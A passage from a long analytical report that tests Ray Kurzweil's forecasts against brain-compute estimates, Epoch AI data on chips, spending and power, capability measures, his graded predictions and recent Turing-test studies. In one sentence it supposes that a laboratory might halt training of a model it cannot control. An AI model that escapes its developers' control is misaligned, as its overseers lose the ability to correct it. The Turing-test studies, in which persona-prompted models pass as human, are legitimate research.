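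- An electrophysiological model, which adds the ion channels, currents and voltages within each cell, would take 10^22.
- A model that also follows the concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters would take 10^25.

Even the first is a thousand times Carlsmith's central figure, largely because the two estimates count operations differently. The roadmap has the computer update every synapse a thousand times a second, whether or not anything has happened there. (The factors Sandberg and Bostrom list for this level in fact multiply to 10^19.) Carlsmith counts operations only when a spike arrives, which by his figures happens at most about once a second. Zanichelli and colleagues find that computing only when spikes occur would also reduce the computation that emulation needs by several orders of magnitude, although current chips and software are poorly suited to this approach.

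The other two levels require more computation because they include more biology. A machine can write a legal brief without simulating any particular lawyer's ion channels, but someone who hopes to survive as an upload may need that detail, because the differences between brains might lie at that level. Going from 10^15 to 10^22 takes 23 doublings, so if capacity doubles every year, a machine that matches what brains do could arrive 23 years before hardware that can run an electrophysiological copy of one. Kurzweil's crossover requires only the first machine, but a merger that replaces the brain altogether may require the later hardware.

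Zanichelli and colleagues think that a large cluster, such as xAI's Colossus with its 100,000 H100 chips, could run a simplified human emulation. They mention a human-scale model that ran on 14,000 chips. But their estimates leave out long-term changes at synapses, so the emulated person could not form new memories. They also warn that memory and the links between chips are now tighter constraints than raw speed. Speed, measured in operations per second, has improved faster than either.

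### Whether ability is fixed

All these estimates are based on totals of cells, connections, spikes or energy, which don't change much when someone learns French. Kurzweil grants that learning adds patterns of connections, but he regards a brain's overall capacity as "highly constrained". Biological intelligence is close to fixed in his account because he measures it in operations per second. A fairer test is whether people can do more than they used to with the brains they have.

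Intelligence tests provide the longest record. Testers scale scores to an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, which puts about two-thirds of people between 85 and 115. In the 1980s James Flynn showed that each generation was outscoring the one before, in the United States and elsewhere. According to *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, two large meta-analyses found an average rise of about three points a decade over the past century. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* reports gains of seven or eight points a decade in some countries.

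A rise this large, in so many places, is good evidence that ability as the tests measure it is not fixed. Most of the proposed causes are environmental, including smaller families, more schooling, better nutrition, less lead in the blood, and more practice at taking tests. *Family-level intelligence and maternal health* cites several studies in which the rise appears mainly at the level of whole families, which would fit changes in how households live. The gain shows up when a later generation takes the test, and does little for people who have already grown up.

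The rise in test scores has since reversed in some countries. One systematic review found falling scores in seven European countries among people tested between 1975 and 2012, and a later synthesis found declines in thirteen countries on several continents. The Nordic armies have especially useful records because they test recruits. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* describes gains in Denmark from the 1950s to the 1980s, particularly among lower scorers, and a decline from the early 2000s. In Norway, scores rose until the mid-1990s, then arithmetic and vocabulary scores fell sharply.

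The decline in scores may not mean that Norwegians became less able. Storsve and colleagues, as described in the Nordic review, attribute it to social and technological change, including outdated vocabulary tests and the habit of leaving calculations to digital tools. A recent study of the Norwegian armed forces suggests that changes in the tests' properties, and in what people specialize in, may explain the trend better than any change in general intelligence. If familiarity with tests can raise scores, some of the earlier rise of three points a decade may not have been a gain in ability either.

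Stimulant drugs and electrical brain stimulation act much faster, within minutes or hours, but their benefits wear off and taking more does not keep increasing them. Neither has greatly improved how well healthy adults think. A future pill that reliably gave everybody five extra IQ points for life would be remarkable, but the Flynn effect produces the same gain in less than twenty years.

Embryo selection could produce a lasting gain, but only in the next generation. A couple using in vitro fertilization would have several embryos tested and implant the one whose genes predict the highest IQ. Simple assumptions give an estimate of the maximum gain. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, and so a variance of 225. If additive genetic differences account for half of that variance, and half of the genetic part remains among children of the same parents, the variance among siblings is about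 56, which gives a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The best of ten draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing the best of ten embryos would gain about 11.5 points over choosing at random. Choosing the better of two would gain about 4.

That assumes a test that measures the genetic contribution perfectly. The gain is proportional to the square root of the share of genetic variance that the test captures, so choosing among ten embryos with a test that captures a tenth of it would gain less than 4 points. This is an average, and a chosen child could still score below an unchosen sibling. This method also has the longest delay, since an embryo chosen today will not start work for about twenty years.

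### Twenty-five years of each

A generous estimate of what biology could gain in 25 years is 20 IQ points, or one and a third standard deviations. This assumes that the fastest rise on record, eight points a decade, continues everywhere without reversing. If machine capacity doubled every year over the same period, it would increase by a factor of about 34 million.

These figures are in different units, and IQ is hard to convert because it is a scale of rank, so a score of 120 does not mean 20 per cent more intelligence than a score of 100. If each standard deviation doubled what a person can accomplish, a gain of twenty points would multiply human ability by 2.5, and machines whose ability doubled every year would match that in sixteen months. If each standard deviation multiplied ability by ten, the gain would be about 22-fold, and machines would match it in less than four and a half years.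 Perfect embryo selection for every child conceived from now on would change little, because the oldest of those children would be about 24 at the end of the period.

If machine capacity keeps doubling, no known biological improvement comes near to keeping up, and Kurzweil is right to treat the brain as fixed. But the comparison favors machines in one respect, because it sets human ability against machine operations. If each doubling of capacity only slightly improved what machines can do, humans and machines would be much more closely matched than they appear from the raw numbers.

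### Gains that leave the brain unchanged

Human beings have made their largest gains in ability without altering the brain. A person with pencil and paper can multiply two ten-digit numbers, which hardly anyone can do unaided. Schools teach ordinary students methods that took the best mathematicians centuries to find. Writing preserves people's knowledge after they die, and firms, universities and markets allow thousands of people to build things that none of them fully understands. Modern people can fly to the moon with much the same brains as their ancestors who could not write. If intelligence is what lets a species solve problems, humanity's has grown enormously without any increase in the number of operations each brain performs per second.

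Kurzweil could reply that these gains are slow, and that population growth would hardly delay the crossover. Economic output, a crude measure of what education and institutions add, takes about 23 years to double at 3 per cent growth a year, and some of that growth comes from computers. Machines can also use the libraries and methods that people have built up, and share what they learn faster than people can.

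The reply answers the objection about the rate of growth, but not the stronger objection to using operations per second as a measure of intelligence. If the same brains can support both a band of foragers and a space programme, most of the difference between the two lies in what people know and how they organize themselves, and a count of operations does not measure either. This applies to machines as well. Even if they performed 99 per cent of all operations, much of what gets done might still depend on people, and machines that learned to work together better could pull ahead without any extra chips.

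## Measurements of machine capacity, and whether it doubles each year

The claim that machine intelligence doubles every year could refer to the computing speed a dollar buys, the world's total stock of AI computing, the efficiency of AI algorithms, or the ability of the finished systems. These grow at different rates. The best public figures come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources used to build AI and the abilities of the resulting systems.

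### What a dollar buys

Price-performance, the quantity on Kurzweil's charts, grows more slowly than the stock. Epoch AI measures it by dividing the combined computing power of all the AI chips that companies bought in a quarter by their combined price. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, it rose by about 49 per cent a year in constant dollars, doubling every 1.7 years (90 per cent confidence interval: 1.4 to 2.3 years). Kurzweil's current figure of sixteen months is at the fast edge of that range, and a doubling time of one year is well outside it.

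The average also combines two very different growth rates. Price-performance grew by only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips replaced the older generation. Whether measurements support the claim of yearly doubling therefore depends on the period they cover.

These figures can be used to check the formula Kurzweil fitted in 2001. Epoch counts bit-operations, the number of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each. At the end of 2025, a dollar bought about 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second, or 1.75 × 10^11 operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so $1,000 bought about 1.8 × 10^14. The formula gives 1.1 × 10^17 for 2026, about 600 times as much. It reaches 1.8 × 10^14 in 2017, so the chips are more than eight years behind it.

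The comparison mostly favors him. An 8-bit operation is close to the simple neural-network operation he had in mind, and Epoch uses peak speeds from specification sheets and the price of the chip without its server. Inflation makes the comparison less favorable, since a dollar in 2001 bought nearly twice what it buys now, but adjusting for it narrows the gap by less than a factor of two. Dropping the acceleration from his formula doesn't help much either. If the doubling time had stayed at the 14.5 months that the curve implies for 2000, $1,000 would now buy about 40 times as much computing capacity as it does.

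If the computing power a dollar buys keeps growing by 49 per cent a year, $1,000 will buy 10^16 operations per second, Kurzweil's estimate for one brain, in about 2036, rather than in 2023 as he predicted. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book, gives a price of one cent by around 2037, but at the current rate it will still be several hundred dollars then. On Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 operations per second for a brain, the chips already cost less than $6,000.

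### The world's stock of AI chips

Chip companies rarely publish how many chips they sell. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates Nvidia's and AMD's sales of each chip model from the revenue in their earnings reports, combined with prices and analysts' reports. It estimates sales of Google's own chips, called TPUs, from the accounts of Broadcom, which supplies them.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* adds up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. The H100, the most common Nvidia chip in 2023 and 2024, performs at most about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second. Epoch estimates, for example, that Nvidia sold about 541,000 of its B300 chips in the third quarter of 2025, worth $23 billion at $43,000 each. A B300 can do about 2.5 times as many operations per second as an H100, so these chips count as 1.37 million H100-equivalents. Most of the estimates have 90 per cent intervals that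 extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Epoch is most confident in the figures for Nvidia and least confident in those for Amazon.

The rate of 3.3 times a year since 2022, a doubling every seven months, comes from a line that Epoch AI fitted to quarterly sales. It is therefore a growth rate for new capacity, although people often cite it as growth in total capacity. Epoch AI finds that sales grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 had set off a rush for chips, and have grown by about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Growth may have slowed further since then, but the evidence is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

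The total stock can keep growing faster than sales for some time after such a rush, because it starts out small compared with what companies are adding to it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, a doubling time of between seven and eight months. If sales continue to double every nine months, the stock's growth will eventually slow to the same rate.

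Rising spending has made the total grow faster than Kurzweil's yearly doubling, even though price-performance has grown more slowly. Quarterly spending on the chips in Epoch's price data rose sixteenfold, from under $4 billion at the start of 2023 to $60 billion at the end of 2025, while the computing that each dollar bought rose only 2.5-fold. Epoch expects investment in AI chips and data centres alone to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, the sum that Kurzweil expected for all computing in 2030.

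The largest single installations have grown at similar rates. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading supercomputers had doubled every nine months, and Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest is now Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with a capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). If a human brain performs 10^15 operations per second, Colossus 2 has the capacity of about three million brains.

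### The crossover, recalculated

By the end of 2025, companies had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s. At 2 × 10^15 operations per second per H100, these chips could perform 4 × 10^22 operations per second in total. If each human brain performs 10^15, eight billion brains perform 8 × 10^24, or 200 times as many. Machine capacity would have to double 7.6 times to match that, or 11.3 times to match Kurzweil's estimate of 10^26 for all of humanity.

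The table gives the crossover year, counting from the end of 2025, for three doubling times and a range of estimates for the brain. The lowest and highest brain estimates come from Carlsmith's report.

| Operations per second | Doublings needed | 7-month doubling | 9-month doubling | 12-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 per brain | 1.0 | 2026 | 2026 | 2026 |
| 10^15 per brain | 7.6 | 2030 | 2031 | 2033 |
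| 10^26 for all brains (Kurzweil) | 11.3 | 2032 | 2034 | 2037 |
| 10^17 per brain | 14.3 | 2034 | 2036 | 2040 |
| 10^21 per brain | 27.6 | 2042 | 2046 | 2053 |

Uncertainty about the brain affects the crossover date far more than uncertainty about the chips. If capacity doubles every nine months, a 1.5-fold error in the chip stock shifts the date by about five months. The delay between selling a chip and switching it on matters even less. Using Epoch's estimate that 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 shifts the date by three months.

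The choice of operation matters a little more. An H100 performs only about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so counting those instead adds one doubling to the number still needed. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported Epoch's first published total in January 2026. At that total, counting 16-bit operations, about nine doublings remain by Carlsmith's figure and nearly thirteen by Kurzweil's. But Epoch leaves out all phones, laptops and game consoles, as well as AI chips from several smaller makers, and including them would bring the crossover forward.

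With Kurzweil's figure for humanity and a nine-month doubling, the crossover comes in 2034. That is later than he predicted in 2002 but close to the forecast he made in 2005. Chips delivered less computing per dollar than he projected, but investors' spending, which his charts do not include, made up for most of the shortfall.

Even an exact date would be of little use in determining when machines do most of the world's thinking. Epoch estimates that the five AI developers with the most computing, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's DeepMind, together used less than half of the running total at the end of 2025. Much of the rest was used for other work. Outside analysts estimated in mid-2025 that about half of Meta's AI computing went to the systems that choose posts and advertisements for its users, which few people would consider superintelligent.

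### Better algorithms

A better algorithm gets the same result from fewer operations, so it has the same effect as extra chips. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues compared more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard tests of predicting text. They found that the computing needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent interval from about five to fourteen months. At that rate, training an equally good model one year later would take about a third of the computing.

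If a laboratory's computing doubled every nine months and its algorithms improved at this rate, its *effective* computing would double in a little over four months. But an algorithm's gain depends on the task, and one that improves next-word prediction may bring a larger or smaller gain in proving theorems. Researchers also often discover an algorithm's benefits only when they try it on a large scale, so multiplying the two rates treats them as more independent than they are.

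Measurements of operations per second can also leave out improvements in the machines. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity for agentic inference, which means running AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6 times in a year, while capacity for 8-bit operations grew 2.6 times. A chip that is idle half the time while data arrives from memory can become much more useful without any increase in its peak operations per second.

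### Why ability has no doubling time

Length can double because two one-metre rods laid end to end make two metres, but intelligence doesn't add up this way. Two people who can each solve easy problems can't necessarily solve a hard one together, and researchers have no agreed definition of twice one person's ability. They can count correct answers, but the count depends on which questions they ask. If a test contains 90 easy questions and 10 very hard ones, a system that goes from 45 correct answers to 90 has doubled its score but may have made less progress than one that goes from 90 to 95.

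The Epoch Capabilities Index tries to avoid this problem by placing many tests and many AI models on one scale. In simplified form, it assumes that a model's score on a test is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and a is how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. The values of C and D that best fit all the results together become the index. A model scores half on a test when its capability equals the difficulty.

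Epoch can choose the scale's zero and unit freely, because the predicted scores stay the same if it adds the same number to every C and D, or multiplies every C and D by a positive number and divides *a* by that number. As with IQ, an index value of 160 therefore doesn't mean a model is twice as capable as one at 80. The index measures only how far apart two models are.

Measured this way, the best score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. These models work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without this feature improved by 6 points a year. So progress sped up, but it looks like a single increase in the rate rather than a continuing one.

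METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures their capacity as a length of time, which is a quantity that can double. For METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on tasks, mostly in software. They then gave the tasks to AI models and fitted a curve relating the chance of success to the time people needed. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task at which it has an even chance of success. The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and reached around 50 minutes for the best model of early 2025. Later models have far exceeded that.

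A model with a one-hour horizon cannot necessarily do everything a person does in an hour. The test tasks are defined clearly enough for a computer to score, whereas much real work has vague goals and requires knowledge of a particular workplace. A model also fails half the tasks at its horizon, so an employer who needs reliable work can give it only much shorter tasks. Finally, the measure uses the time a task takes people to represent its difficulty for machines, and the two can differ greatly. Multiplying two 100-digit numbers by hand would take most people hours, but a pocket computer does it instantly.

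The straight line on one measure is consistent with the doubling on the other. If a model's horizon doubles each time its capability rises by eight points, a steady rise of 14 points a year will double the horizon about every seven months. Someone could also define a new index as 2 raised to the power of the old one, and ability would appear to grow exponentially without any change in the models. Anyone who claims that intelligence grows exponentially therefore needs to name the scale, and Kurzweil's count of operations is one possible choice.

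A single score also doesn't show how much a system's ability varies between subjects. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score in September 2026, at 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Astra set a record of 170 on mathematics, but scored 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 reached 167. At 14 points a year, that three-point gap is less than three months of progress. Each model's strengths and weaknesses relative to a person may differ by much more, which an average over tests cannot show.

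### AI that works on AI

In Kurzweil's model, computers help people design better computers. This feedback could become much stronger if AI systems did the research themselves. One possible sign of this comes from OpenAI. Epoch reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs, had recently been doubling about every month when valued at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

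This is good evidence that the researchers find the agents useful, but weaker evidence that research has sped up, because it measures spending rather than results. A researcher might run ten agents on a problem and keep one result, or use them for experiments that were not worth doing before. If spending kept doubling every month, it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, so growth must slow before long.

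One measure of AI's output is how often mathematicians report its help in their papers. Epoch found that the share of new mathematics preprints (papers that authors post before review) acknowledging help from AI rose from 4 per cent in April 2026 to 25 per cent in August. In 6 per cent of preprints, authors credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Some of the rise may come from authors becoming more willing to admit using AI, but such a large rise in four months probably reflects a real change in how mathematicians work. In biology, 17 per cent of preprints acknowledged a language model.

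The Capabilities Index has not yet started to curve upward, as it should if this work were already feeding back strongly into AI. The feedback may be weak, or AI research may be getting harder about as fast as the agents improve, which is the case where p is below 1 in Kurzweil's equation. The agents' heaviest use is also very recent, and models trained with their help may not have appeared yet.

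### Power, chips and money

At today's efficiency, the crossover would need more electricity than the world produces. Epoch AI's Venkat Somala and colleagues estimate that AI data centres had about 30 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, comparable to the peak demand of New York State. The crossover would require 200 times as much computing, which would take 6,000 gigawatts, while the world's power stations generate about 3,500 gigawatts on average. Eight billion human brains, at 20 watts each, use 160 gigawatts in total.

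Chips are becoming more efficient. By the specifications in Epoch's sales data, Nvidia's older A100 can draw about 1,270 watts for each H100-equivalent of computing, the H100 700, the B300 about 550 and Google's TPU v7 about 410. Even if the average chip in 2031 needs only a quarter of the power per operation that the average chip in use today does, the crossover would take 1,500 gigawatts, more than two-fifths of all current electricity generation. Builders can complete a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years, but the crossover would require about 1,500 of them.

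Somala found that shortages of high-bandwidth memory and of the advanced packaging that joins memory to processor held back AI chip production in 2025, rather than a shortage of processor dies, where the calculations take place. The four largest designers of AI chips used around 90 per cent of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced dies. Manufacturers can expand both memory and packaging, though memory has risen to 63 per cent of the cost of a chip's components. Modis was right that growth can run into limits, but in this case production still had considerable room to grow.

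Demand has not levelled off as he expected either, at least so far. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) finds that demand for the output of language models appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it, and the price of an hour on an AI chip rose by about 30 per cent in 2026.

Money is the tightest constraint on the dates in the table. To grow capacity 2.5 times a year while price-performance improves by 49 per cent, the industry has to raise its spending by about 68 per cent a year. Starting from about $1 trillion in 2026, it would have to spend around $13 trillion in 2031, more than a tenth of current annual world output. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the combined investment of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle is on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Any further increase would then have to come from savings,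 borrowing or new investors.

If spending instead stays at its 2026 level and price-performance keeps improving at its recent rate, the crossover moves from 2031 to about 2036 assuming 10^15 operations per brain, and from 2034 to about 2042 using Kurzweil's total. A collapse in investment would delay it further. The faster timetable requires spending that is possible only if AI makes the world economy grow much faster, so the yearly doubling partly depends on the economic transformation it is supposed to cause.

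The leading laboratories may reach the limits before the industry as a whole does. OpenAI's computing grew about fourfold a year through 2025, faster than the world total. In a scenario from Epoch, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with a fifth of the world's AI computing, and their computing quadruples each year while the total triples. Within five years they would use about 80 per cent of the total, and after that their computing could grow only as fast as the chip industry. A laboratory may also choose to stop training a model it cannot control, which would slow the growth of ability while the stock of chips kept rising.

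## How past forecasts have turned out

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Two of those years have passed, and people who have compared his predictions with what happened give him scores from 7 to 94 per cent. The scores differ mainly because people disagree about what he predicted.

The two highest scores for Ray Kurzweil's predictions are the ones he gave himself. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports that he judged 102 of 108 predictions for 2009 to be entirely or essentially correct. In a longer review, *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010), he counted 147 predictions and called 115 of them entirely correct. He called another 12 "essentially correct", meaning that he expected them to come true within a year or two. He combined these two groups to claim a success rate of 86 per cent, and marked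 17 of the rest as partly correct and only 3 as wrong.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, had other people rate the predictions and got a very different result. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) divided the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements, and nine volunteers rated them on a five-point scale from true to false. Of their 531 ratings, 42 per cent were true or weakly true and 46 per cent were false or weakly false. A second group, from the volunteering website Youtopia, gave harsher ratings, with 30 per cent true and 57 per cent false.

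### Why the scores differ

Kurzweil's leniency about dates explains little of the gap between his assessment and Armstrong's. Without the 12 near misses, Kurzweil's score would still be 78 per cent. Armstrong was lenient too, and explains in a companion post, also called *Assessing Kurzweil*, that volunteers could accept any prediction that had come true by 2011.

The larger disagreement is over what the predictions meant. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and he marked this correct. Some of his examples fit, such as health monitors woven into undergarments. But he also counted phones and music players in people's pockets, and illustrated the point with a travel jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. Armstrong told his volunteers to judge each statement as a reader in 1999 would have understood it, and to give no benefit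 of the doubt where it was ambiguous. Few such readers would have taken a phone in a pocket for a computer embedded in clothing.

The volunteers may instead have judged the predictions too harshly. One commenter on Armstrong's post suggested that people often don't know how far the newest technology has spread, and so mark true predictions as false.

The score can also depend heavily on how a grader divides up the text. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first statement false and the second true, which gave Kurzweil half marks for a wrong idea about roads. A grader who required both statements to be right would have given him none. If a prediction consists of three independent statements, each with a 42 per cent chance of being right, all three will be right only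 about 7 per cent of the time.

The programmer Dan Luu gave Kurzweil a score of 7 per cent in *Futurist predictions* (Luu, 2022), using a list of his predictions from Wikipedia. Luu's scores for other forecasters show why a percentage alone is a poor measure of skill. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3 per cent and the economist Bryan Caplan scored 100, but Caplan mostly bets against other people's bold claims, and anyone can get a high score by predicting very little. Armstrong therefore thought that even 30 per cent was respectable for statements as specific as Kurzweil's, and called him an acceptable forecaster who was very poor at assessing himself.

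Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, treat that weakness as a reason to doubt his later predictions. If he counts his misses as hits, he has no reason to change his method.

### The predictions for 2019

In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 34 volunteers and 105 of Kurzweil's statements about 2019. Kurzweil did considerably worse this time. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that 12 per cent of the statements were rated true, 12 per cent weakly true, 15 per cent weakly false and 52 per cent false.

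| Who graded | Year predicted | True or mostly true | Partly true or undecided | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

In *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, Armstrong told the volunteers to ignore the effects of COVID-19. Kurzweil had predicted that most teaching and meetings would take place remotely. This was false in 2019 and became true for a while in 2020, but because of the pandemic rather than accelerating returns.

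The volunteers gave their highest accuracy rating to the prediction that a human underclass would still be an issue. Almost as high was their rating for a more impressive prediction, that people would use nearly unbreakable encryption while databases recorded practically every move they made.

### Computing compared with medicine and the body

These totals combine all subjects, so comparing subjects requires looking at individual predictions. Kurzweil's best predictions concern software. In the 1980s he predicted that a computer would defeat the world chess champion by 1998, and one did in 1997. He also predicted that in 2019 neural networks would be widely used, and that people would widely use speech recognition and machine translation in ordinary conversation. A commenter on Armstrong's post, who had graded some of the predictions himself, observed that much of this came true only in the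 last few years before the deadline. Nobody in 1999 would have expected it just by extrapolating from the translation methods of the time. The commenter thought Kurzweil usually erred by overestimating how much hardware and biology would change.

Kurzweil's hardware forecasts have had mixed results. He expected a supercomputer to reach 20 petaflops, or 2 × 10^16 operations per second, by 2009. By his own account, the fastest machine of 2010 was nearly eight times slower, and IBM planned to start up a 20-petaflop machine in 2012. The same shortfall led one critic to call the prediction "laughably wrong" and Kurzweil to call it a few years off. If speed doubles every year, an eightfold shortfall is a delay of three years. His prediction that carbon nanotubes would be common in computer circuits by 2019 was wrong, since chipmakers still use silicon.

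The predictions involving the body were the least accurate. The volunteers unanimously judged five of the statements about 2019 false, and all five concerned virtual reality good enough to stand in for physical presence. Kurzweil had expected phone calls with three-dimensional images projected into the eye, and a completely convincing artificial sense of touch across the whole body. These devices would only have had to stimulate the eyes and skin from outside, which is much easier than connecting a computer to the cortex.

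Kurzweil wrote in the 2001 essay that life expectancy was growing by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would grow by more than a year every year, so that people's remaining years would increase as they aged. Luu finds that the actual rate at the time was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and that much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up. By 2016, 15 years after the essay, Kurzweil had postponed the date by about 18 years, to 2029.

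Kurzweil's forecast that humans will merge with machines depends heavily on two others. He expected mature nanotechnology around 2025, which would make it possible to build complex machines molecule by molecule. The nanobots he wants to send into the brain require it. Researchers can make particles small enough to circulate in the blood, but they cannot yet make such robots. He also expects scientists to have reverse-engineered the brain by 2029. They have three years left, and they still cannot record all the inputs to a single neuron in a living animal.

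No single correction fits Kurzweil's record, though some readers have suggested that he is right about what will happen but that everything takes ten years longer than he thinks, or twice as long. The chess computer came earlier than he predicted, the supercomputer came about three years late, and the predicted date for extending life has moved later by more years than have passed. Doubling his timescales would move human-level AI, which he predicted in 1999 for 2029, to 2059, and the Singularity, which he predicted in 2005 for 2045, to 2085.

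### The bet with Mitch Kapor

Kurzweil bet on his forecast of human-level AI by 2029. He recalls that his critics thought the forecast was decades or centuries too early, or that human-level AI would never happen. In 2002 he and Kapor put up $20,000 through the Long Now Foundation, which administers long-term bets. Kurzweil wins if a computer passes a Turing test by the end of 2029, and the money will go to a charity of the winner's choice.

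The rules, in *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002), are demanding. Three human judges each exchange text messages with one computer and three people, for two hours apiece, which makes 24 hours of interviews in all. The computer then has to do two things:

1. It must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human.
2. It must hold its own in a ranking. Each judge ranks the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the three people.

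A three-member committee appoints the judges. Kurzweil and Kapor, or people they designate, hold two of the seats and choose the third member together. The committee must also decide details that the published rules leave open, such as how many of the trials in a session, which has at least three, a computer must pass.

The rules also define a human being, excluding anyone whose intelligence has been enhanced by a machine, "whether used externally" or through neural implants. A merged person therefore couldn't be a judge or one of the people the computer competes with, and couldn't compete as the computer either, because a computer may not include biological neurons. The exclusion makes sense in a contest between people and machines, but it doesn't fit well with Kurzweil's argument that nonbiological intelligence will still be human, since here he agreed not to count even a person with an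 implant as human.

In a film Kurzweil was making in 2010, a computer character called Ramona fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes it in 2033. He wrote that Kapor would then win their bet, but that his own vision of the future would be "essentially correct". That is a reasonable way to describe a four-year miss in a forecast made thirty years ahead. Kurzweil also used "essentially correct" as a category when he graded his own predictions.

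### Turing tests that models have passed

In 2014 the promoters of a chatbot called Eugene Goostman said it had passed the Turing test. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil found the chatbot lacking, did not claim the money from his bet on the test, and expected a long period of dubious claims.

The evidence that machines can pass the Turing test has since become much stronger. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, who released their first results in 2025, ran a version in which a judge chats with a person and a machine at the same time and then decides which is human. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, count a machine as passing if judges pick it as the human at least half the time, and three systems passed. Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, reports the results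 of five-minute games with 126 students and 158 people recruited online. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73 per cent of the time, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56 per cent of the time, and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23 per cent of the time.

These results depended on the researchers' instructions to the models, which were to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and slang. When the researchers told the models only that they were taking part in a Turing test, GPT-4.5's score fell to 36 per cent and LLaMa's to 38. Giving the judges more time did not help them much. In a repeat with 205 new participants and fifteen-minute games, GPT-5 scored 59 per cent with the persona and LLaMa again scored 56.

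In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) let ChatGPT 5.2 write its own instructions and ran 36 games in Finnish. They expected the model to do worse than in English, but it did well. Seventeen judges correctly identified the human, 16 mistook the machine for the human and 3 were undecided. Judges often took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author. They gave this reason explicitly in 23 rounds and were right in only 2, because the model had usually written the more colloquial answer. A 95 per cent interval for the difference between the shares of right and wrong verdicts runs from about −30 to +36 percentage points, so the judges may have been better than chance, but 36 games were too few to show it.

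None of these experiments followed the rules of the bet, so none could settle it. The Finnish games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, but each judge asked only about five questions and spent part of the time answering someone else's. Two hours with each candidate would let a judge return to earlier answers, look for contradictions and teach the candidate something new. Better-chosen judges might also be more accurate. In the American experiments, the students, who could ask one another about their campus, were slightly more accurate than the people recruited online.

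Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines the predictions of many volunteers, now expect Kurzweil to win. *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) concerns this bet. In September 2025 the question was still open, and 524 forecasters put the chance of a pass at 85 per cent. On a related question, about a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test, the central estimate was April 2029, with a range from September 2026 to December 2033. That estimate is close to Kurzweil's date, which critics once said was decades or centuries too early.

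Those questions are about convincing conversation, which is narrower than the superiority in most fields that Kurzweil expects by 2029. Forecasters on the same website gave a 96 per cent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity", but by 2040 rather than 2029. All three questions are about machines alone, not about merging them with humans.

### What his record can support

Kurzweil's correct predictions give some support to his forecasts about AI, but less than their number suggests, because many of them are not independent. If computers keep getting cheaper, predictions about laptops, supercomputers and portable devices will tend to come true together, so a hundred such predictions may amount to only a few independent tests of his judgement.

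They give even less support to his forecasts about merging. Cheaper computing helps engineers design implants, but it does not make brain tissue tolerate them, shorten clinical trials or make healthy people willing to have surgery. His predictions about medicine and the senses faced obstacles more like these, and they failed most clearly. His forecast of merger itself is still untested, because he does not expect it until the 2030s.

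## Clinical trials of brain-computer interfaces

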